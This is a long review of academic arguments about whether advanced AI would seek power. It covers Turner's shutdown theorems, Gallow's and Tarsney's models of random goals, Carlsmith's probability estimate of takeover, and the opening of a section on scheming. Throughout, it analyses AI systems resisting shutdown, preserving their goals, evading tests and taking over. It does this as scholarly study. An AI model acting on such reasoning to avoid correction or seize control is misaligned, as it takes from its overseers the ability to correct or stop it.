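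Their own CoinRun example suggests that the random draw is unrealistic. The compatible set includes reward functions that send the agent to any spot in a new level, since no new level appeared in training, so an agent with a goal drawn at random from that set could have gone anywhere. The real agent went to the end of the level, as it had in training. Training a neural network favours some of the goals that fit the data over others, a tendency researchers call inductive bias. The habit the agent carried over was the wrong one, so the result isn't reassuring. But it does suggest that predicting what a trained system will do when someone tries to shut it down requires finding out which habits it carries over.

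The proof also assumes that the shutdown state did not occur in training. Developers can train a system to accept shutdown, but this again raises the question of whether the training would carry over to unfamiliar circumstances. Hadshar omits these conditions when summarizing the result, writing that Krakovna and Kramar show that "agents which learn a goal are likely to engage in power-seeking". Tarsney is warier of theorems in this family, and thinks that those that depend on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to the claim that power is a convergent goal.

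### Turner's verdict

On 16 May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Markov decision processes), the blog post that had introduced the original results. Turner called the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner thought it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do, and expected it to harm the intuitions of researchers who read it.

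In the 2021 paper, the reward function is the agent's goal. In practice, developers use reward during training to adjust a network's internal settings. Rewarding a network for reaching coins makes the behaviour that led to coins more frequent, but the network may or may not acquire the goal of getting coins. If the goals of trained systems are not their reward functions, counting reward functions doesn't show how many of the goals that training could produce would lead to power-seeking.

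According to the note, the 2022 paper treats reward more realistically. Turner was later harsher about both papers, describing them as irrelevant counting arguments in a critique of similar arguments about scheming.

Turner's change of mind does not invalidate the proof, and he never said that the mathematics was wrong. His reason for changing his mind matters more than the change itself. It applies most directly to the 2021 theorem and less to Krakovna and Kramar's work, which distinguishes the learned goal from the training reward but still represents that goal as a reward function.

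The theorem is still a good reply to the critics it was written for, who dismiss the whole worry about AI seeking power as a projection of human urges. Turner and colleagues' planners have no survival instinct and no wish to dominate, yet avoiding shutdown is optimal for most of the reward functions they could have. The result is also a fair warning to anyone who plans to build a powerful maximiser and write its reward without thinking about shutdown. That warning is close to Omohundro's claim that the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

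For many goals, the reason to avoid shutdown does not depend on a counting argument. Clark points out that if a goal takes time to achieve, an agent that stops early achieves less of it. This argument applies to agents that regard their goals as settled and see no value in letting people correct them. Clark grants that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to make a prediction. For example, a delivery robot has a reason to stay switched on until it delivers the last parcel, but how far it would go to do so depends on its other goals.

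## What follows if an AI's desires are drawn at random

The theorems about shutdown support a forecast only if the machine's goal is drawn at random from the goals they count. People who rely on this premise often leave it unstated, but two philosophers have stated it and worked out how a machine with random desires would behave. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), finds that such a machine would lean towards certain kinds of choice, but too weakly to make catastrophe the default. Tarsney answers that power is a convergent goal in several precise senses, though this convergence may be a poor guide to what a machine will do if we know nothing else about its goals.

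### Gallow's machine

Gallow's machine, Sia, is superintelligent and never makes a mistake about how to get what it wants, but we know nothing about what it wants. He represents Sia's desires by giving each world, meaning a complete way things could turn out, a number for how well it would satisfy them. Sia always takes the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how probable each world would be if Sia took that act.

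He then treats the numbers as random draws that meet three conditions. We expect no world to score better than any other, high scores are as likely as equally low ones, and we learn nothing about the others from one world's score. He justifies these conditions by orthogonality, on the independence reading. But he raises the worry that a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other desire. He calls this a fair concern but sets it aside, along with the question of why a clever machine must have desires at all, to see whether the rest of the argument works if the premise is granted.

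His test for convergence is also generous. If Sia has *n* options, he counts an option as convergent when its probability is above 1/*n*, so with ten options a probability of 11% is enough.

Like Thorstad, Gallow separates the claim that something would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent would pursue it, but he focuses on cost. He is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Some people have told him that a superintelligence could get wealth and technology at much lower cost than we can. He answers that a cost is something you don't want, so anyone who says that Sia's costs are low is assuming something about its desires. He is right that what Sia minds doing depends on its desires, but its chance of succeeding does not, and greater intelligence should raise that chance whatever it wants.

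### A single choice

Suppose first that Sia makes only one choice. Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of random scores. Each score is as likely to fall above the common average as below it, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative.

This limits how well anyone can predict Sia's favourite act. The favourite must beat every rival, and an act beats any given rival half the time, so no act can have more than a 50% chance of being the favourite. Gallow also proves that, as long as no world could result from two different acts, each of *n* acts has a chance of at least 1/2^(*n* − 1), which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

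To find where an act falls between these limits, he also assumes that every world's score is drawn from the same bell curve. He then proves that Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In an example with three acts, each world's score has a standard deviation of 1.

| Act | Where it leads | Standard deviation of its expected utility | Chance that it is Sia's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
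| C | One world, for certain | 1 | 38% |
| B | Two worlds, with a chance of 1/2 each | 0.71 | 33% |
| A | Four worlds, with a chance of 1/4 each | 0.5 | 29% |

Each figure in the third column is the square root of the sum of the act's squared probabilities. For B, that is the square root of 1/4 + 1/4. An act that could lead to many worlds averages good scores with bad ones, so its expected utility is seldom very high or very low. The certain act is therefore more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. Gallow gives the same three percentages in an example with abstract acts.

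The certain act gains less than five percentage points over an equal split. It's also unclear whether this helps Bostrom's case. Gallow points out that a machine about to improve its own mind can't know what it will choose afterwards, so self-improvement seems to leave more to chance. And if Sia is a new and disruptive presence, its survival may make the future harder to predict than its destruction would.

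### Choices that lead to other choices

Bostrom's convergent goals mostly put an agent in a good position for later, so single choices test them poorly. Gallow therefore considers sequences of choices made by two kinds of planner. A resolute planner settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated planner predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and takes that as given when it chooses now.

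In his example Take or Wait, Sia can accept the prize on offer today or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when Sia takes a prize. If there are five prizes, each equally likely to be Sia's favourite, Sia has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day. The resolute planner waits because four of the five possible plans begin with waiting, and the sophisticated one waits because it compares today's prize with the best of the other four. With 100 prizes, the chance of waiting is 99%. The same arithmetic leads most reward functions to favour avoiding shutdown. This bias towards waiting is strong, unlike the bias towards certainty.

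Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. In his example, Sia can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or switch to new desires that will make it choose *a*. Even if Sia cares whether its desires change, there are only three possible outcomes, and it keeps its old desires in two of them. If its scores for these outcomes come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three. Gallow claims only that the probability is above 50%, and he thinks the same reasoning should apply to many other decisions.

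In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author reject this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality alone does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Once an agent gives up a goal, they say, it no longer has that goal, so it is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. The objection is weaker against Gallow's example, because Sia still has its original desires when it chooses and ranks all three endings by them.

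A bias towards having more choices can work against survival. Gallow's example is a game of Russian roulette. At each stage Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which carries a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose the game allows up to five pulls and a resolute Sia is equally likely to adopt any plan. It then has six possible plans, which are to stop after zero, one, two, three, four or five pulls. Five of the six begin with pulling the trigger, so Sia has an 83% chance of pulling it at least once and about a one-in-three chance of dying.

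### Why this falls short of doom

None of these biases is directed at people, so Gallow asks whether they would still lead Sia to get rid of us. History might be more predictable without humans, but a plan to exterminate humanity depends on how humans respond, which might be very hard to predict. Sia might have more choices left if nobody could threaten it, but other agents also force decisions on us, and a universe without them might offer few. Sia might resist people who wanted to change its desires, but people could also be useful to it. Thorstad relies on Gallow's discussion when he argues that an agent that likes to keep its options open has no clear reason to disempower humanity.

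Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People like round numbers, so someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia could be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be very unlikely to exterminate humanity.

This warning applies well to choices with a huge number of options, but less well to Take or Wait, where the bias was 80% or 99%. Gallow can still defend his conclusion there because he has a natural way to assign probabilities to desires but not to the decisions Sia might face. If the important decisions look like Take or Wait, with human control as the prize that ends the game early, random desires would cause trouble most of the time, but if they look like his roulette game, Sia may well destroy itself.

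Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite Gallow and think the strength of convergence arguments is still an open question. They are sympathetic to another reason to worry less, which is that machines might want some power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. A state that seeks power needn't destroy its competitors, for example, because it may give at least a modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. This is a good reply if machines will have values of that sort, but anyone who accepts the random draw can't use it, because a random draw is as likely to give Sia a mild dislike of other people's welfare as a mild concern for it.

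### A million small steps

In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Jeremy Gillen objects that none of Gallow's models include actions like the ones on Bostrom's list. He suggests a richer environment that lasts a million steps, in which a list of 1,000 numbers describes the state of the world. At each step, the machine can either make a small change to the list or improve its technology, resources or intelligence, which would make its later changes larger or more accurate. Gillen expects that, for the vast majority of random utility functions, the machine would make these improvements early and use the added power for the rest of its time.

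Gallow replied that he was not at all confident what would happen in that environment. He was sure only that any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. He saw two opposing biases, since more plans go through an early gain in power, but those plans are also less predictable. Gillen answered that the environment could offer the same number of actions whether or not the machine improved its technology. He also argued that the relevant question was how likely the best plan is to begin with an improvement, not which of two complete plans is better.

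Gillen is right about that. Suppose there are 100 equally likely plans and 90 of them begin with gathering resources. Each plan has a 1% chance of being chosen, and in a comparison of any two, each is equally likely to be preferred, yet the machine gathers resources 90% of the time. Gallow's 50% ceiling limits the probability of each plan, not of a step that many plans share, as his own Take or Wait example shows.

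It is less clear that most of the best plans would begin with an improvement. Suppose a robot can either fetch a ladder or do nothing, and then makes one of eight moves. With the ladder, the eight moves produce eight different arrangements of a room. Without it, they produce only four of those eight, because some moves have the same result. If the robot cares only about the final arrangement, it needs the ladder for half of its possible favourites and can reach the other half either way. If it tosses a coin when either choice works, it fetches the ladder 75% of the time. But if its random desires apply to the whole sequence of events, including whether it fetched the ladder, there are 16 possible sequences, eight with the ladder and eight without, and the probability falls to 50%.

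So the answer depends on what the desires are about. Gallow takes them to be about whole stories, because a real agent can care about what it does along the way. A machine that loves calculating pi might not want to interrupt its calculations to turn humanity into computers. Other readers of his draft replied that an agent usually values similar worlds similarly, which his third condition rules out. A robot that likes a tidy room will like it nearly as much whether or not it used a ladder. The closer those two values are, the closer its choice comes to the 75% case. That seems a better description of most machines that people would want to build, but it is a substantive claim about their goals, and the random draw was meant to avoid such claims.

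### Tarsney's definitions of power

Tarsney tries to defend the part of the convergence thesis that he thinks is true. His agents face a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. At any point in the tree, an agent's options amount to a set of lotteries, each assigning a probability to every outcome. Roughly, an agent has more power the wider this set is.

To express ignorance about a random agent's goals, he assumes that any rearrangement of its values is equally likely and that nothing is ruled out in advance. He also assumes that the agent does not value all outcomes alike, since it would then have no goals. Unlike Gallow, he does not assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A kind of power is weakly convergent if a random agent, choosing between two positions, is at least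 as likely to choose the more powerful one as the other, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to.

| What it takes to have more power | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery available in the other position, and at least one more | Strict |
| Every lottery available in the other position, with room to improve on each in every direction | Absolute |
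| The same as the first row, but after relabelling the outcomes | Weak only |
| The same as the second row, but after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

Relabelling makes it possible to compare positions that lead to different outcomes. But it weakens the result in the third row, because the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents who would have chosen that position anyway.

Tarsney applies the first two definitions to Bostrom's list. A machine that survives can always do nothing, and so can get roughly what it would have got by being destroyed. It can also ignore unhelpful information. More money, energy or computing power might improve its chances whatever it wanted, though he admits that this takes quite a bit of idealisation. The argument about survival does too, since it assumes that the machine doesn't care whether it sat idle or ceased to exist. If desires can apply to whole stories,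 as Gallow holds, these are different outcomes and the first two definitions no longer apply.

Gallow had predicted that results of this kind would be easy to prove and not very interesting. If power is the costless ability to get what you want, he wrote, then of course it is useful, but so are costless birthday candles. Tarsney concedes that his first two results are elementary, but argues that they also have implications for risk. If one position is more powerful than another in the second sense, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept some small chance of a bad outcome to reach it. The same isn't true of candles, because an agent with no use for them need not accept any risk to get them.

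Tarsney's framework also avoids a difficulty that Sharadin raises for Bostrom in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. Sharadin considers two accounts of promotion from the philosophical literature, one based on probability and one on fit, and argues that neither supports this claim. Tarsney doesn't need an account of promotion, because he predicts an agent's choice directly from its expected utility. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and admits that this is a substantive assumption.

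### Why power is often a poor predictor

Real options are seldom as easy to compare as the table requires, because nearly every choice closes off some possibilities that another would leave open. Tarsney proves that any definition of power that ranks every pair of positions will get some predictions wrong, unless we know more about where the agent's goals came from.

The proof uses two positions, illustrated here with ten outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, and each of the other nine then has a probability of 1/9. In the second, it can raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/4, and the other nine have 1/12 each.

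Suppose an agent is easy to please and values nine of the outcomes at 1 and one at 0. In the first position it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1, while in the second it gets only 11/12. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so it gets 1/9 in the first position and 1/4 in the second. Both agents are compatible with complete ignorance about *which* outcomes the agent likes. To predict the choice, we have to know whether the process that made the agent tends to produce agents that are easy or hard to please. Neither position is more powerful in a sense that would let us predict the choice without knowing this.

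The theorems about shutdown and Gallow's biases all rest on comparisons in which one option gives an agent more of the same kind of power. They don't directly apply when an agent must choose between protection from its worst outcome and a better chance at its best one, because those are different kinds of power.

### When total power is within reach

The difficulty disappears for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing can be better than that for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever it wants, so easily pleased and demanding agents alike would choose it if they had to give up nothing for it. Absolute power is an idealisation, but small changes in what an agent can do make only small changes in how it values its position, so something close to absolute power is almost as attractive.

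Tarsney leaves calculating particular probabilities to future work, but an example illustrates the risks such an agent might take. Suppose an agent's values for ten outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, the best of the ten is worth 0.91 to it and the worst 0.09. An agent with those values that now faces an equal chance of all ten outcomes expects 0.5. It would take a gamble between absolute power, which would secure its best outcome, and its worst outcome if the probability of failure was below 50%. If its prospects were already worth 0.85, it would take the gamble only if that probability was below about 7%.

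Tarsney draws the same contrast. If a future AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, we can infer a lot from convergence about what it will be tempted to do, unless its prospects are already very good or seeking power would require great sacrifices. We may be able to infer little if AI systems instead live in a crowded world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for near-absolute power and pursuing power means giving up a quiet private life. The prediction therefore also depends on a claim about how far ahead of everyone else a machine will get, which is close to Bostrom's premise about a decisive strategic advantage.

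Even absolute power need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody is worse off. He thinks one agent's power probably does come at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't give way, but he does not prove when this is so.

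### Random desires and real training

Neither philosopher claims that AI systems actually get their goals by random draw. Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument. Tarsney writes that he has made no argument that the goals of real AI agents will be random "or anything close to" it. Krakovna and Kramar also presented the random draw as a simplification, and they applied it only to the goals that fit an agent's training.

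Gallow says at one point that if we create a superintelligence without designing its desires, we should think of ourselves as sampling at random from all possible desires. This doesn't follow, because training would still favour some desires over others, even if nobody chose them.

Tarsney uses the random draw to represent ignorance, and used that way it still gives a reason to be careful. He points out that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligence will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He also suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think a basic aversion to seeking power is as likely as a basic attraction to it. Once we learn that developers rewarded the machine for leaving power alone, or for acquiring it, we have a reason to depart from equal odds, and how far depends on how well that training works.

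## Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking

Unlike Gallow's and Tarsney's results about random goals, a forecast about real systems needs claims about engineering, business and politics. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to state those claims and give each one a probability. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Hadshar later reviewed the evidence on claims adapted from Carlsmith's premises.

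### The six premises

Carlsmith considers only what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make plans in pursuit of objectives and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from more power over it.

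Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. For example, an employee who cleverly steals from the company is misaligned, while one who gives a poor presentation is just bad at the job. Misaligned power-seeking includes hacking into extra computers, resisting shutdown and misleading the people in charge.

The table gives Carlsmith's premises, with short names that Thorstad added. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all the premises are true.

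| Premise | Claim about the years to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
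| Power-seeking | Some systems in use do seek power in such ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for disasters that don't fit all six premises, such as a system that escapes from a laboratory before anyone decides to use it. He asks readers to treat the numbers as very rough. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

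Small increases in four premises would double the total to about 10%: incentives to 90%, alignment difficulty to 50%, power-seeking to 75% and disempowerment to 50%. Carlsmith soon revised his estimate by about this much, and in May 2022 he added a note putting it above 10%. In a talk at Harvard that March, he said he had become more worried, especially about those four premises, but he gave no new figures for them. In some moods his estimate reached 40% or higher. The people he asked to review the argument gave estimates from very low to 70% or 80%.

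Carlsmith suspected that multiplying the probabilities of many premises biases the result downward, because people hesitate to call any single claim nearly certain. Someone who gives every premise 80% ends up at 51% with three premises and 26% with six. A shorter version in the appendix to his report, with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, still came to about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six premises.

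### Why alignment might be hard

Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the total, and he gives disempowerment the same 40% as alignment difficulty. But the later premises are about the dangerous systems described in the alignment premise, which helps explain their numbers. He puts power-seeking as high as 65% because he is by then assuming that dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and tempting to use. Someone who was certain of the alignment premise and kept his other numbers would arrive at 13% instead of 5%. If they were certain it was false, most of the 5% would disappear.

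The premise compares two engineering tasks, and its wording accounts for Garfinkel's point about cleaning robots. Carlsmith agrees that companies wouldn't sell many robots that killed their owners' cats, but he worries about systems that behave well enough to sell and would still seek power in some situations they meet later, as in Garfinkel's unhappy valley.

The orthogonality thesis contributes almost nothing to this premise. Carlsmith mentions it in a footnote about the catastrophe premise, where he asks whether AI systems that took over might still create a good future because all sufficiently intelligent minds come to want the same good things. He doubts this, since a program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, as it became more intelligent. But he adds that Bostrom's thesis covers only what is possible "in principle", and that intelligence and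 goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. The thesis helps support a premise that Carlsmith said at Harvard is rarely the crux.

Carlsmith expects alignment to be difficult because of how people make AI systems. Developers usually train a system on a proxy for what they want, such as approval from human raters. Approval is a good guide while the raters understand what the system is doing, but a system cleverer than they are could earn high ratings by hiding things from them. In an early example of a proxy failing, a program rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course drove in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure may not be enough, because training selects systems that score well without controlling why they do. A system trained on mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit might learn to look for green arrows rather than exits.

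Carlsmith also expects AI to be harder to make safe than earlier technologies. Engineers understand why a bridge stands up, but they find out much of what a neural network can do by experimenting on it. An unsafe AI system might also try to pass its safety tests, which a faulty plane does not do. A plane crash is over once the plane hits the ground, but a system that copies itself and gathers resources becomes harder to stop, like an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory.

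Carlsmith retells a case from a simulation of evolution run by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop his digital organisms from reproducing faster. After each mutation, his program tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to slow down at random, so that some fast ones got through. The organisms didn't understand what they were doing, so the case shows that selecting against a visible behaviour can produce concealment without intent to deceive. One simulation can't show how often this would happen in AI training.

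Carlsmith still gives the alignment premise less than even odds. Developers will have strong reasons to train out any power-seeking they can see, and he thinks this may solve much of the problem. Pretending to be safe makes sense only for a system that cares about what happens after its release and expects to benefit, and he isn't sure how common such systems will be, especially if people are looking for them. The 40% is his judgement of how these considerations balance rather than a calculation, so it is a poor basis for a precise forecast. But it gives critics a definite claim to dispute, which Bostrom's phrase "plausible default outcome" did not.

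### From a wrong goal to a bid for power

Instrumental convergence matters much more to the argument than orthogonality does. A system with a wrong objective may do only limited damage. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it is meant to serve. This could be very harmful, but it wouldn't threaten humanity. The danger would be much greater if the system also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or prevented engineers from overriding it. Carlsmith uses instrumental convergence to explain why we should expect such behaviour from systems with wrong objectives.

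Carlsmith's version of the thesis is that, by default, if an APS system plans in pursuit of objectives it shouldn't have, there will probably be some physically possible situation in which it would seek power in unintended ways. He calls this an empirical claim and allows for exceptions. The grid system, for example, might plan carefully how to favour one town but never consider plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because training had discouraged them. He finds this hard to picture in a system that understands how useful power would be, since it would have to keep overlooking something it was well placed to notice.

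A claim about *some possible situation* is fairly weak, because that situation might never arise. It could be true even if the grid system never sought power in any storm it faced. At Harvard, Carlsmith made the stronger claim that misaligned behaviour in a given situation strongly suggests power-seeking in that same situation.

When an audience member asked why anyone should believe in instrumental convergence, Carlsmith gave three reasons. Technology, energy and survival would help with many different objectives, people like money, and Turner's theorems show that many objectives are better served by keeping options open. Only the second reason is evidence of what agents actually do, since the other two are about what would be useful to them.

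Carlsmith's report also cites an OpenAI experiment in which programs playing hide-and-seek learned to take control of boxes and ramps in their simulated world, although they were rewarded only for hiding or for finding the hiders. Some critics object that most people are not especially hungry for power. Carlsmith answers that the odds of founding a billion-dollar company are too poor for most people to devote their lives to it, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

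This is compatible with Thorstad's remark that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because picking up the cheque, unlike robbing a bank, harms nobody. People take power when doing so does little damage to anything they care about, including other people. What an AI would do therefore depends on whether, given its goals, disempowering humanity would be more like picking up the cheque or robbing the bank.

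The gap here is between Thorstad's usefulness claim, that power would help agents achieve many goals, and the catastrophic pursuit claim, that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Some authors define convergence by usefulness alone. In *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) define it as the claim that subgoals such as acquiring resources and resisting shutdown "are useful for achieving a wide variety of final goals". But in the argument they review, "under certain assumptions", advanced systems are likely to engage in dangerous power-seeking. Thorstad quotes similar definitions of convergence from Leonard Dung and from Richard Ngo and Adam Bales.

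This narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend, but the other assumptions then have to explain why the systems would be willing to seek power and how much they would seek.

Carlsmith's list has no separate premise for the catastrophic pursuit claim. His power-seeking premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and his disempowerment premise covers the escalation from that damage to the end of human control. He gives the disempowerment premise 40%, mostly because of how people might respond. After a serious incident, companies might recall products and governments might ban some kinds of system, much as accidents helped turn the United States away from nuclear power. But competition, haste or hidden failures might keep people from doing enough. He doesn't separately estimate how likely the systems would be to want so much power.

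Carlsmith can reply that no single system has to meet Thorstad's description of an agent that seeks catastrophic power, because the disempowerment premise is about the combined effect of many systems' power-seeking. Carlsmith pointed out at Harvard that humans dominate chimpanzees although no individual human took over from them. If each of 1,000 systems took 0.1% of what people control, people would be left with nothing. For this to happen, though, many systems would have to be misaligned at once, and people would have to fail to stop them as the losses mounted.

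### How wrong the goals would have to be

Thorstad considers a common informal argument for the catastrophic pursuit claim, which he calls the argument from misalignment. Its premises are that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents and that misaligned agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that the first premise is easy to accept only if even slight misalignment counts. A system that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow a government.

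Carlsmith describes two errors that would be serious enough. An agent might treat the disempowerment of humanity as much less bad than it is, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowerment, which he calls rapid swamping. He asks why anyone should expect either error.

Part of the answer is that a small error can lead to swamping if the goal has no upper limit. Suppose a system values each cup of green tea at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at minus 1 billion. If every extra cup counts as much as the last, and control of the world would let the system arrange for disempowered people to drink 2 billion extra cups, it will prefer to take control. If it instead stops caring about tea after the first thousand cups, it will never make that trade. The danger depends on whether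 the misplaced value levels off as well as on how large it is. Thorstad is still right that someone has to show that training produces goals of the dangerous kind.

A badly chosen instruction is one proposed source of serious errors. Thorstad quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad answers that this assumes a machine with a primitive grasp of morality and of what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI chatbot that he calls far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, replying that it would want to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

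This is decent evidence against the danger that a machine will follow an order literally because it doesn't know what people mean. A model that can explain why the tumours would be wrong doesn't have that problem. It is much weaker evidence of what a powerful agent would do. The chatbot had no drugs to test and nothing to gain from the tumours. Developers train chatbots to give answers like this one, and a model that answers well in conversation may not behave as well over months of independent work. A system with bad intentions would also have given the reassuring answer. Thorstad himself remarks in the same paper that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by telling us its plans.

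Carlsmith had already granted that capable systems will probably understand what people want. He thinks the hard part is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. Bostrom made the same reply about his happiness machine.

Thorstad has a better argument about breadth of training. A simple program trained on a game about opening chests may learn to collect keys and ignore the chests. A model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make this kind of mistake, and he expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems meet more varied situations, as happens with people. He adds that no known example comes close to the degree of error a catastrophe would require, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

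Broad training should reduce ordinary mistakes, but developers can't safely train a system in the situation that matters most, where it really could take power. Carlsmith points out that a system has more influence on the world in use than in training, and that a sufficiently sophisticated agent might notice the difference. Thorstad has shown that small errors in training don't prove large ones, but his evidence doesn't establish how a system would behave the first time it could take power.

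### When taking power is easy

Defenders can also answer that an AI in a strong enough position wouldn't need extreme values to take over. Carlsmith develops this answer in a later essay, the second in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, where he also admits that his earlier work had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". He writes that an AI may have some reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to, so a forecast has to consider all its options and motives.

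Carlsmith lists the conditions under which he would expect an AI to go rogue, meaning to seek power in ways that nobody intended. It has to act on plans and consider plans for taking power. It has to care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. Taking power must also look better to it than the best alternative.

To explain the last condition, Carlsmith describes an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money if she has to live on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught. If success would be 1 unit better for her than staying honest, and getting caught would be 100 units worse, the theft is worthwhile for her only when her chance of success is above about 99%.

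An AI that could take over the world with near certainty would have little reason to fear failure. If it also had many ways to do so, it could probably find one that it didn't mind using. An AI that objected to violence, for example, might find a nonviolent way. Carlsmith concludes that only a very weak form of convergence is needed in this case, because the AI only has to prefer having taken over, even slightly, to its best alternative.

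Thorstad's example of the bank customer still works as a reply, because the customer would refuse even if he were sure of getting away with it. An agent might find a route to power that it didn't mind and still dislike a world in which people no longer govern themselves. On Carlsmith's account, this dislike makes power less attractive, and if it is strong enough, the agent won't take power however easy that is. So the defenders' answer requires an AI that gives human control less weight than whatever it would gain by taking over, though the AI need not hate people or care only about paperclips. This is close to Thorstad's catastrophic underweighting. The more open-ended the AI's other goals are, the more it would gain by taking over, and the more weight it would have to give human control to hold back.

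All of Carlsmith's conditions are predictions. He is fairly confident about planning, because companies want AI systems that can carry out a week-long coding project or run a business. He is less sure about long-term goals. Many useful tasks are short, and he knows of no strong argument that systems with unlimited time horizons would be commercially useful, though helping with a retirement portfolio requires looking years ahead. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, opens with the claim that "humans will likely build advanced AI systems with long-term goals". Support for this claim has to come from what developers will want and what their methods will produce, since neither orthogonality nor convergence supports it.

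The boldest prediction is that taking over will be easy. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) suggests that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on this assumption, and that without it the AI faces a much more complicated decision. In the later essay, Carlsmith calls it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. But many slightly weaker systems would exist by then, and some would be helping to guard the new one or working for its developer's rivals. He is much less confident that power-seeking will look worthwhile to an AI than that developers will build agents with the other properties on his list.

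Using other AI systems as guards is also risky, because they might cooperate with the system they are guarding or go rogue separately. Carlsmith expects that, if development continues, humanity will probably come to depend on AI systems not choosing to seek power, on people successfully limiting those systems' options, or on both.

A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* objected that the argument for expecting a violent takeover "proves too much", because the world is already full of powerful agents that don't fully share one another's values. The comparison is good if power remains spread out, since attackers would then lose a lot and could often gain more from trade. It is much less reassuring if a group of AI systems could win while losing almost nothing. How well it applies depends on how far the most capable systems get ahead of everyone else and how readily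 they would act together.

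## The counting argument for scheming

In 2021 Carlsmith treated scheming as one of several things that could make alignment hard. He later devoted a whole report to it, *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023). In it he asks how likely it is that an AI that performs well in training does so largely as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems.

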